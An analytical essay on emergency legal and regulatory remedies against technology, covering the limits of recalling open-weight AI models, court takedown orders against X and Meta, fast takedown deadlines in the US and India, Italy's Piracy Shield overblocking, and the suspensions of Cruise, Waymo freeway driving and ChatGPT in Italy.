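A developer can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but cannot alter or disable the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

A court could still order the developer to remove its official copies, stop releasing new versions and tell hosting sites which files to look for. It could order a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, to delete copies and block new uploads. It could also order cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. The plaintiff would generally have to sue each company or show that the company was acting in concert with the developer. Private users who had already downloaded the model would be almost impossible to reach.

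Blocking new uploads would be hard because users routinely compress models or train them further. Either process changes the file, so a filter that looks for exact copies would miss the altered version. Facebook had the same difficulty with edited versions of the Christchurch video. Many developers also release models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to copy and share them, so a developer who regrets the release can't use copyright to stop people who follow the licence terms.

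An export rule like the one for gun files could reach more people. The Commerce Department had to write a special provision to keep those files under export control after someone posts them online, and it could try the same with model parameters. A company would probably object that this restricts speech. The Third Circuit's 2026 decision on the New Jersey law would help the government, because Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive use. That decision may not stand, since Defense Distributed asked the U.S. Supreme Court on 10 August to review it, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

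The best evidence on recall comes from models that companies withdrew or tried to withdraw without a court order:

- Meta gave its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone leaked the parameters about a week later. Meta sent takedown notices to hosting sites, but copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.
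- In April 2024, a Microsoft team withdrew its WizardLM-2 models about a day after release because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already saved copies and soon uploaded them again.
- The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Other users maintained a copy on the same site.

In all three cases, the model remained available to anyone who looked for it. But the companies made little effort to have the copies removed, so the cases don't show what a determined campaign against every large host could do, or how many people gave up when the official link stopped working. Measuring the effect on users would require comparing use of the model, or the harm it caused, before and after the withdrawal.

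People who think delay still helps can point out that most users won't try hard to get a model. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an image model if it took one click, but 900 give up when they have to search for a copy. If each would have done the same harm, the order prevents 90% of it. Delay can also give defenders time to repair vulnerable systems, which is what the MBTA wanted. If the developer stops improving a model, it gradually falls behind newer ones, and so do the attackers who depend on it.

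The opposing view is that a recall mostly stops people who would do little harm. If one skilled group would do nearly all the damage and already has the file, deterring 900 casual users achieves almost nothing. Researchers and businesses that obey the order lose the model, while the group keeps it and can train it further. Publicity from the order may also attract people who would otherwise never have heard of the model, as happened with the bank's records.

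Which view is right depends partly on the size of the model. At four bits per parameter, a common degree of compression, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, so most people would have to rent computers to use it. A court could order the main companies that rent them out to refuse to run the model, which could plausibly cut casual misuse for months. Such an order would do much less to prevent misuse of the small model, or misuse by a group with its own hardware. In those cases, only an order issued before the release is likely to work.

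## Removing online content by court order, deadline and automatic blocking

A harmful post on a large platform is easier to remove than a file on thousands of private computers, because one company can delete it. The hard part is deciding whether it should, which takes courts days or weeks. The United States now gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, India gives them two or three hours for many kinds of content, and in Italy a broadcaster can make internet providers block a web address within 30 minutes.

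### An 11-second video and a worldwide order

On the evening of 15 April 2024, an attacker repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel as he gave a sermon in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. An 11-second video of the attack spread on social media. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order platforms to remove material so violent that the country's film classifiers would probably refuse to classify it. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), X was told of the video on the day of the attack and replied that the regulator should use its legal-requests form. The regulator did so on 16 April and received ticket numbers but no decision. The same day, it issued a formal notice that listed 65 posts and required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove them, normally within 24 hours.

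Some other platforms deleted the video. X agreed only to geoblock the 65 posts, which hid them from anyone with an Australian internet address. People in Australia could still see the posts by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. The Commissioner therefore asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts from everyone worldwide.

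Justice Kennett heard the request on 22 April, a week after the stabbing. He treated the hearing as ex parte because X's barrister, who joined by video link, had no formal instructions and had only just received the papers. He gave X 24 hours to hide the posts behind a notice that users could not click away. The order was to last two days, but on 24 April he extended it to 10 May because X needed time to gather evidence. On 10 May, after hearing both sides, he extended it over the weekend. On Monday 13 May, he refused to extend it again. The three-week interim injunction ended at 5 p.m. that day, as the eSafety Commissioner's *Statement on Federal Court decision* (2024) confirms.

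When deciding whether to grant an interim injunction, an Australian judge asks whether there is a real issue to be tried and then where the "balance of convenience" lies, which is roughly the balance of hardships in the US test. Kennett accepted much of the Commissioner's case. He read the statute as protecting everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users, and nobody disputed that only worldwide removal would keep the posts from all of them. He also had no doubt that X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts.

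But Kennett did not think the law could require X to do so. The Commissioner's reading would let an Australian official decide what people everywhere could see on social media, including people with no connection to Australia. Courts presume that a legislature does not mean to regulate matters that belong to other countries, a principle known as the comity of nations. Kennett held that Parliament would have had to state clearly that it wanted this result, and it had not.

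The judge would have refused the extension anyway on the balance of convenience. In his view, an early order that affects millions of people outside the case needs strong prospects of success, strong evidence of harm and good reason to think it will work. The video was still available on other platforms, though harder to find. Experts for both sides agreed that no US court would enforce the order against X. The Commissioner's side suggested that an unenforceable order might still educate or deter, but the judge questioned X's "amenability to education and deterrence".

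The reasoning seems right for this video. Without a count of the people in Australia who watched it through a VPN, it is hard to say how much the geoblock missed. Within Australia, though, the worldwide order could have blocked only those additional viewers, and it would have set a precedent that less scrupulous governments would like to have. The reasoning would be less persuasive for an intimate image, because viewers in every country harm the victim. Enforcement would also be easier if the company kept substantial assets in Australia.

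After three weeks, the court had still not decided whether the video was violent enough to fall under the law. The footage does not clearly show a knife, and X argued that no reasonable official could have classed it as banned material. Kennett found the point arguable and left it to a separate tribunal. He also forbade publication of the 65 addresses, since anyone with a VPN could have used them to find the video. This avoided part of the problem in the WikiLeaks case, where news of the order led readers to the documents, though the dispute still got plenty of coverage. The Commissioner dropped the court case in June.

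### Feed settings before a Dutch election

A platform can easily hide 65 posts, but courts have more difficulty when an order requires a company to rebuild part of its product. The Dutch foundation Bits of Freedom found this when it sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Meta offered one, but Bits of Freedom complained that the apps did not keep the user's choice and made the option too hard to find. Bits of Freedom brought summary proceedings shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, when the content of people's feeds mattered more than usual.

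On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court gave Meta two weeks to fix both problems. Meta had to keep a user's choice in place when the user moved to another part of the app or closed and reopened it, and make the option easy to reach from specified home pages and from Reels, the section for short videos. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

The two weeks ended on 16 October, 13 days before the vote. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the order and 69 days after the election. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because of bugs.

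When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled on 10 March, Meta no longer contested, for the purposes of that appeal, that it had broken the Digital Services Act, though it said it would contest this in a full case. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency and money. Meta argued that the matter was no longer urgent after the election. The court disagreed, because Bits of Freedom wanted to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information. The election had made the matter more pressing, but users still had an interest in the order afterwards.

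The judges doubled the cap on the penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old cap after 50 days of noncompliance, which the court thought too weak an incentive for a company of its size. It refused to raise the cap to €100 million, as Bits of Freedom wanted. It also rejected a complaint that a small downward arrow on Instagram was too obscure a way to reach the other feed, finding that people generally know what such an arrow does.

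Bits of Freedom won almost everything in the end, but too late for the election that had made the case urgent. The appeal judges said that their earlier suspension had implicitly recognised that the two-week deadline was unrealistic. A judge in summary proceedings cannot easily test a company's estimate of how long engineering work will take. Setting an impossible deadline makes a suspension more likely, while a generous one lets the company finish after the election. A smaller measure, such as a prominent notice telling users how to change their feed, might have reached voters in time.

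### The 48-hour duty in the United States

Legislatures can avoid part of this delay by setting the deadline in advance. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic AI fakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images on request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content.

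The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request. The request must state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent and identify the image well enough for the platform to find it. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The victim does not need a lawyer, a bond or proof of irreparable harm, so a teenager who could not afford an injunction can still use this remedy.

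The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty, and a platform that ignores it risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. On 11 May, the agency wrote to major platforms to remind them of the coming deadline, according to the National Law Review. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that fail to act on a valid request or have no process for making one. Its guidance to companies, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests giving each request a tracking number and updating victims on its progress. This is sensible partly because it records when the 48 hours began.

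None of this shows how many images came down within 48 hours, how many platforms missed the deadline or how many lawful images platforms removed. Complaints to the FTC will be only a partial measure, because a victim who gets no reply has a reason to complain, while someone whose lawful photo is removed may not know that the removal was connected to the Act.

The FTC also recommends hashing, which gives each removed image a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise it if someone uploads it again. Hashing can still miss edited versions, as it did with the Christchurch video.

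Critics object that a short deadline encourages platforms to remove images without checking them, and the penalties support this objection. Suppose a platform gains $1 from keeping a lawful image online and will certainly pay $53,088 if it leaves an unlawful one up. It then benefits from keeping an image only if the chance that the removal request is valid is below about 0.002%. If the FTC punishes only one failure in a thousand, the threshold rises to about 2%, so the platform would still remove nearly every reported image. The Act also shields platforms from claims over good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and gives the uploader no right to contest a removal.

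Someone could use this to remove a newsworthy photograph or to harass a performer who posts lawful adult images. Still, a wrongful removal usually does less harm than leaving up a real victim's picture, so a rule that errs towards removal can be better even with a fair number of mistakes. More time would not help much with the hardest question, which is whether the person consented. Consent is rarely visible in the image, so a moderator would know little more after a week than after an hour, and the platform would have to ask the uploader. Congress could have let uploaders object after removal, as US copyright law does, without making victims wait longer.

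### India's deadline of three hours

India went much further with rules announced on 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later. Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026) reports that platforms must now remove content within three hours of a government or court order, down from 36. The rules came in a package about labelling AI-generated images and videos, but the shorter deadlines apply to all content, according to *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). For some complaints from individuals, including those about intimate images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two.

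India's three-hour takedown deadline applies to platforms including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, in a country with more than a billion internet users. PPC Land's *India forces social media into three-hour takedown deadline* (2026) cites industry observers who call the deadline one of the world's most aggressive. The EU has a one-hour deadline, but only for terrorist content. A platform that misses the Indian deadline risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post, which could cost it far more than a fixed penalty.

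The three-hour deadline for obeying an order from the authorities removes the platform's chance to catch an official's mistake. In the Australian case, X took 18 days from the first hearing to prepare its winning argument. Under a three-hour limit, it would have had to hide the posts worldwide before its barrister had instructions, and then ask to restore them. In theory, speed should still harm accuracy less than it does under the American rule, because an official or a judge has already decided that the content is unlawful, and the official can take as long as necessary before the three hours begin.

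SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* raises this due process concern and notes that the amendments also expand officials' power to order removals. Gaikwad and Mishra (2026), in *Three Hours To Comply*, see a broader shift from moderating content after complaints to controlling it in advance with software. That seems plausible, since a company that may get an order at night or on a weekend has good reason to automate its response. The software can find and hide the listed posts in seconds, but it can't tell whether a satirical video of a minister is illegal.

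Supporters of the rule can fairly answer that 36 hours is far too long for a fake video that starts a riot or appears on the eve of an election. That is a strong argument for a three-hour limit in those cases, but it doesn't justify the same deadline for an order about an old post that hardly anyone is reading.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

In Italy, a private company can start a block on online content without getting anyone's approval first. The system, called Piracy Shield, began operating in early 2024 to stop illegal streams of football matches, which lose most of their value when the match ends. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, runs it under a law that Parliament passed unanimously in 2023. An Italian technology firm linked to an intellectual property law practice donated the software.

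A rights-holder, such as a league or broadcaster, first asks AGCOM for a precautionary order. Sky Italia, for example, filed the request that led to AGCOM's *Determina 65/26/DDA* (2026). Once it has an order, the rights-holder can keep adding newly found addresses through the platform, with evidence of the illegal stream. The platform stores that evidence, but nobody reviews it before the block. Internet providers must block the addresses within 30 minutes and have no power to refuse.

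The initial order therefore covers many addresses that no official has looked at. AGCOM issued 30 precautionary orders in 2025, which led to blocks on more than 50,000 domain names and 6,657 IP addresses, according to L'Indipendente's *I quotidiani italiani vendono un decimo delle copie rispetto a 25 anni* (2026). That is an average of over 1,600 domain names per order.

Most of what went wrong happened because blocking an IP address can block many more sites than blocking a domain name. A domain name, such as example.com, usually belongs to one site. An IP address is the numerical address of a machine on the network, and hosting companies often put hundreds or thousands of unrelated sites on the same one. If a provider blocks that address to stop one pirate stream, it also blocks all the other sites there.

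Within weeks, in February 2024, a Piracy Shield block on a single IP address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. The address belonged to Cloudflare, a US company that relays and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. At that point, Piracy Shield had no procedure for lifting a block.

Since Parliament changed the law in October 2024, the owner of a blocked address can ask AGCOM to lift the block. AGCOM has up to five days to do so if the owner shows that there is no illegal activity, whereas a rights-holder waits at most 30 minutes for a block. The owner must also find out about the block, but AGCOM does not publish its list of blocked addresses and has reportedly refused several requests for it. Since 2025 it has had a website where people can check one address at a time. The 2024 amendment also loosened the standard for blocking, from addresses used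 only for illegal activity to those used "predominantly" for it, without defining the word.

The most famous mistake began at 18:56 on Saturday 19 October 2024, when a rights-holder reported drive.usercontent.google.com, an address that Google Drive needs to deliver people's files. A person checking the request before approving it could have recognised the mistake from the word "google" in the address. Providers blocked the address, and Google Drive and YouTube stopped working properly in Italy. AGCOM lifted the block several hours later, but many providers' systems had stored the old instruction, so problems continued into the next day. Cloudflare says Google Drive was disrupted for more than 12 hours. AGCOM gave the sports-streaming company DAZN a warning for the report, according to Cronache della Campania's *Dazn warned by Agcom for causing Google Drive to be blocked* (2024).

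### Measuring the overblocking

The best evidence on lesser-known mistakes comes from *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, which used a block list leaked on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The person who posted the list said the data were random, but the researchers tested the entries against AGCOM's checking website and a similar site run by an Italian internet provider. They confirmed that providers had blocked 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names between February 2024 and June 2025.

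They then looked for other websites that depended on the blocked addresses. In June 2025, they found 7,114 domain names for such sites, of which 1,931 still responded. They opened each of those by hand and found 510 sites unrelated to streaming, 617 related to it, and 804 they could not classify. The unrelated sites included a car mechanic, a nunnery, an accountant and 19 Albanian websites that shared one address. They found another 665 unrelated sites among domain names that had been affected by blocks earlier but no longer were.

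These are minimum figures because the researchers could not see every site on the internet and counted only sites whose pages still loaded. They also assumed that every domain name on the list was a pirate site, so the count would not include a mistake like the Google Drive block.

Blocks on 131 IP addresses accounted for 508 of the 510 sites, and blocks on domain names accounted for the other two. Those 131 addresses were about 1.2% of the IP addresses still blocked at the time. A regulator could accurately report that around 99% of its IP blocks had no confirmed victim while hundreds of businesses were still offline in Italy. The error rate per block is a poor measure of the damage because one bad block can remove 40,000 websites, or 60, as happened with three of these addresses.

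The errors grew worse over time because Piracy Shield's blocks do not expire when the match ends. The blocks disrupted affected sites for about 320 days on average. At least 24% of the blocked IP addresses belonged to ranges that companies lease to one another, so an address that carried a pirate stream in March may belong to a hotel in September. The researchers found 453 addresses that companies had leased out only after the block, and 451 of them were still on the list. One Portuguese hosting company noticed that its customers' email to Italy had stopped working and asked for a new address, without learning that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one.

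AGCOM later removed more than half of the blocked domain names from the list, more likely to make room than to correct errors. Piracy Shield could originally hold only 18,000 names, and AGCOM had removed only 1.4% of the IP addresses, where most of the known mistakes were.

The researchers had historical data for 6,630 of the blocked domain names. After the block, 4,039 of these (61%) began to point to at least one IP address that was not on the list. This suggests that pirates were evading the blocks but doesn't prove it, since websites also change addresses for ordinary reasons. An Italian viewer would still have needed a way around the block on the domain name itself, such as a foreign lookup service.

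### AGCOM against Cloudflare

Those lookup services led to the largest legal fight over Piracy Shield. Cloudflare runs a free public one, 1.1.1.1, which translates domain names into IP addresses for users worldwide. People who use it can avoid an Italian provider's block on a domain name. In *Delibera n. 49/25/CONS* (2025), dated 18 February, the regulator AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to stop translating the reported names and to stop routing traffic to the reported addresses.

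Cloudflare did not comply and challenged the order in court. AGCOM fined it €14.2 million, about 1% of its worldwide turnover. TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* reports that the company called filtering 1.1.1.1 "impossible" without hurting performance for everyone. AGCOM disagreed, citing Cloudflare's "high technological competence" and saying the company could carry out targeted blocks promptly, according to heise online's *Cloudflare record fine*.

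AGCOM is probably right on that technical point, since other large lookup services can block a name in one country, and Google's has begun to do so for Piracy Shield. Cloudflare's complaint about the process is much stronger than its technical argument. *Standing up for the open Internet*, by Nemeroff and Terrell, sets out the company's view that private firms decide what to block without a judge, a public record or a hearing for the site's owner. Both work for Cloudflare, but the Twente researchers' account of the system supports them on each of those points. Nemeroff and Terrell also say that the fine should have been about €140,000, because Italian law caps it at 2% of revenue in the country.

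AGCOM has defended Piracy Shield by citing the number of domains and IP addresses it has blocked, according to slides from a meeting of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. Those numbers show that rights-holders use the system heavily, but they don't measure whether fewer people watch pirated football, and they include sites blocked by mistake, such as an accountant's. A better defence is that a live match would be over, and the stream would have moved, before a court could hold an ordinary hearing with both sides. Spain's football league estimates that illegal streaming costs it around €200 million a year, so the losses may well be large, though the league has an incentive to choose a high figure.

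On 17 July 2026, the regional administrative court in Rome rejected all of Cloudflare's challenges and upheld the fine. Cloudflare had argued, among other things, that jurisdiction belonged to the regulator in Portugal, where it has its European seat, that AGCOM had given it no hearing before the order, and that AGCOM had not checked whether the reports were reliable. The court found these claims inadmissible or unfounded, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. Cloudflare called the ruling "deeply disappointing", in translation, and said it would appeal (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*). The ruling allows AGCOM to run the system this way for now, but it is not evidence of how many innocent sites the system blocks.

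The Paris Judicial Court was more flexible in a similar dispute. In April 2026, it ordered Cloudflare to use "any effective means" to keep people in France from reaching 37 domains linked to pirate streams of motor racing. Cloudflare blocked the domains on the network that delivers websites' content, but not on its DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1. The broadcaster Canal+ asked for penalties of €50,000 per site per day, but the court refused in October, relying partly on Canal+'s own statistics (Van der Sar, *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*). An order that specifies the result but not the method lets the company choose its most precise tool. The drawback is a second round of litigation over whether the tool worked.

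### How much accuracy the speed costs

The available figures are not enough to give an error rate for each deadline, from three weeks down to 30 minutes. Piracy Shield's count of 1,175 unrelated websites comes from blocking infrastructure, while the American and Indian deadlines mostly concern individual posts and images. Removing one image by mistake cannot take an unrelated website, such as a nunnery's, offline. Comparing their error rates would therefore mix the effect of the deadline with the effect of what is being blocked or removed.

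In Italy, wrongful blocking seems to result less from the 30-minute limit than from the absence of any check. A person could have caught the Google Drive report in a few seconds. Before blocking an IP address, software could look up what else is hosted there, much as the researchers did afterwards, and send addresses with many sites to a person for review. The lookup would miss some sites, but the 40,000 behind the Cloudflare address would have been hard to overlook. If the check took ten minutes of a two-hour match, rights-holders would lose at most about 8% of the protection they want.

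Expiry dates would burden them even less. A block that lasts 320 days to stop a two-hour broadcast lasts almost 4,000 times as long as necessary. France used to combine a check by its regulator with time-limited blocks, and Sommese and colleagues think the time limit is probably why there were few complaints of collateral damage there. Complaints are a poor measure, since many victims never find out why their site went down, and France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking. Even without evidence from complaints, time limits make sense because a mistaken block that ends with the match lasts only hours.

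Legal questions are much harder to speed up than factual ones. Someone can check in ten minutes that an address belongs to Google, but Justice Kennett needed two sets of lawyers, evidence on US law and a weekend to decide whether an Australian official could control what the rest of the world sees. A fast system has to guess at the law in a case like that, so it is sensible to keep the first order narrow. X's geoblock was narrow because it only hid the posts from most people in Australia while the court decided whether anyone could demand more.

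## Regulators that stop a product first and hear the company afterwards

An emergency agency order can stop a whole product or one dangerous part of it. If the company needs a permit, the regulator can suspend the permit, which makes it unlawful for the company to carry on. California has done this twice with driverless taxis. (A government can also impose a licence requirement on a product that had none, as in the US export-control order that took two AI models offline in June 2026.)

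Most software needs no permit, so a regulator that wants to stop a product has to rely on a general duty, such as the duty to handle personal data lawfully. It then orders the company to stop whatever breaches that duty. Italy used data protection law this way against ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

### The suspension of Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove off. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

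The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. The DMV said the video it saw at that meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video at the meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

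On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, the DMV suspended Cruise's two permits for driverless cars, one for testing and one for public service. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) bases the suspension on the department's findings that the cars were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and that its testing posed an unreasonable risk. The suspension had no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

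Cruise had five days to appeal but didn't. It paused its San Francisco taxis after the order, as Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis* reports, and two days later it stopped driverless operations in every other city. The DMV had tried a narrower measure in August, halving Cruise's 300-car San Francisco fleet after one of the cars hit a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

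Cruise's driverless cars probably did little harm of the same kind in the 22 days before the suspension. Cruise later told federal regulators that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The cars were covering roughly a million miles a month, so the chance of a repeat in those 22 days was between 0.7% and 7%. The collision rates are Cruise's estimates, and it had reasons to choose low ones.

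Cruise fixed the software fairly quickly, recalling 950 cars in early November to install an update that would keep them still after such a crash. But the DMV had also accused the company of misrepresenting what happened, which a software update could not address. A regulator that doubts a company's account of one accident has to doubt the rest of its safety data. Cruise's chief executive resigned that month. The company never got its California driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

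### The bar on Waymo's freeway driving

The DMV's rules in 2023 gave it fairly little room to tailor its restrictions. In April 2026, it adopted new ones that let it limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes a much faster power, which lets local emergency officials declare an area off-limits, for instance around a fire. The company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A mistaken order does very little harm, because it covers a small area and ends with the incident.

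Seven months later, the DMV used its wider powers against Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

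On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating cars without a human driver on any California freeway. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports.

The department had much better information than in the Cruise case, because Waymo had already tried to fix the problem and failed. Similar incidents on 18 May had led to an earlier restriction, and Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide. In June, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It updated its software and resumed freeway rides from late July. Even without a full investigation, the November incidents were strong evidence that the update had not worked. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement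 of Reasons*, its new rules also authorize it to request specific information about incidents on public roads. It therefore depends less on what a company chooses to show at a meeting.

The order was far narrower than the one against Cruise. Waymo could keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week across its markets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that Waymo could also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The ban took effect on 11 November, but the public did not hear of it until 17 November. By then, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

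To regain permission to drive on freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV has given no timeline. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the DMV's rules let it revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk" but don't define the term, which leaves the agency a lot of discretion.

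### Whether stopping the cars makes people safer

An order against a driverless taxi can cause crashes if its passengers switch to more dangerous cars. Waymo says that in more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

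Independent evidence also favours the cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In the small sample from Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

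Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, we would expect about 2.8 more crashes if an order moved a million miles of Waymo trips to human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, said in July that regulators and the public should judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles, not on "overreactions caused by a single viral video".

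That is a good argument against suspending Waymo altogether, but a weaker one against the freeway bar. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025. Human drivers also crash less per mile on freeways than on city streets, so Waymo has less room to improve on them there. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by an older version may be weak evidence about the current one. Under the bar, some passengers will still take Waymo, on a slower route along ordinary streets.

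An average over all driving can also hide a rare, serious fault. Waymo pointed out that the November incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. But even if its cars had entered 15 work zones without hurting anyone, the chance of an injury each time could still be as high as 18%, using the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator that waited for enough data to rule this out would have to let more cars drive among construction workers.

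The DMV's decision seems right to me on this evidence, mainly because it stopped only the kind of driving in which a known fault had recurred. The same calculation is impossible for Cruise. The IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, but the company had not provided the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, became concerned about ChatGPT in early 2023, there was no permit to suspend, and the EU AI Act, which has its own emergency powers, was still a draft. The Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires every organisation to have a lawful basis for using personal data. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national authority temporarily ban the use of that data.

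On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of some subscribers. Ten days later, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Its president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases. Besides citing the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, gave out false information about people, and did not check users' ages.

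Formally, the Garante had restricted the use of data, not banned ChatGPT. But a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI could obey only by withdrawing the service. The company blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March, the day the Garante announced the order. If it refused, it faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

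OpenAI had no EU office at the time, so the Garante could issue the order without waiting for another regulator. When a company has its main European base in one EU country, the regulator there normally leads.

OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the regulator published its conditions for lifting the ban. By 30 April, OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, including that of people who had never used ChatGPT;
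- stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- give people ways to object to the use of their data, and to have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased;
- ask users in Italy to confirm their age before they could return.

The Garante gave it until the end of September to introduce a proper age-verification system. It also required a public information campaign.

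ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block. OpenAI had added a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training, and it asked Italian users for their age. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to erase the information instead. These changes did not settle whether it had been lawful to train ChatGPT on personal data from the internet.

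The full case took much longer. In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for lacking a proper legal basis and failing to report the March 2023 leak. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulment came almost three years after the emergency order ended and could not restore the four weeks of service that OpenAI and its Italian users had lost.

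### What the ban did to Italian programmers

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study how much people depended on ChatGPT. For their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in output elsewhere from the change in Italy after the ban. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally over the same period.

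"The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology – Evidence from Italy's ChatGPT Ban" reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. That is a suspiciously large effect for a product four months old. For total output to halve, the programmers who produced half of it would have had to stop work entirely, or nearly all programmers would have had to produce half as much as usual. A local event or a few big projects could also easily distort two days of data.

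*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, found a different result. It used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and also measured code quality. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after they lost access, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps the beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions from the chatbot. I put more weight on the second paper, which makes it hard to say that the ban harmed Italian programmers overall.

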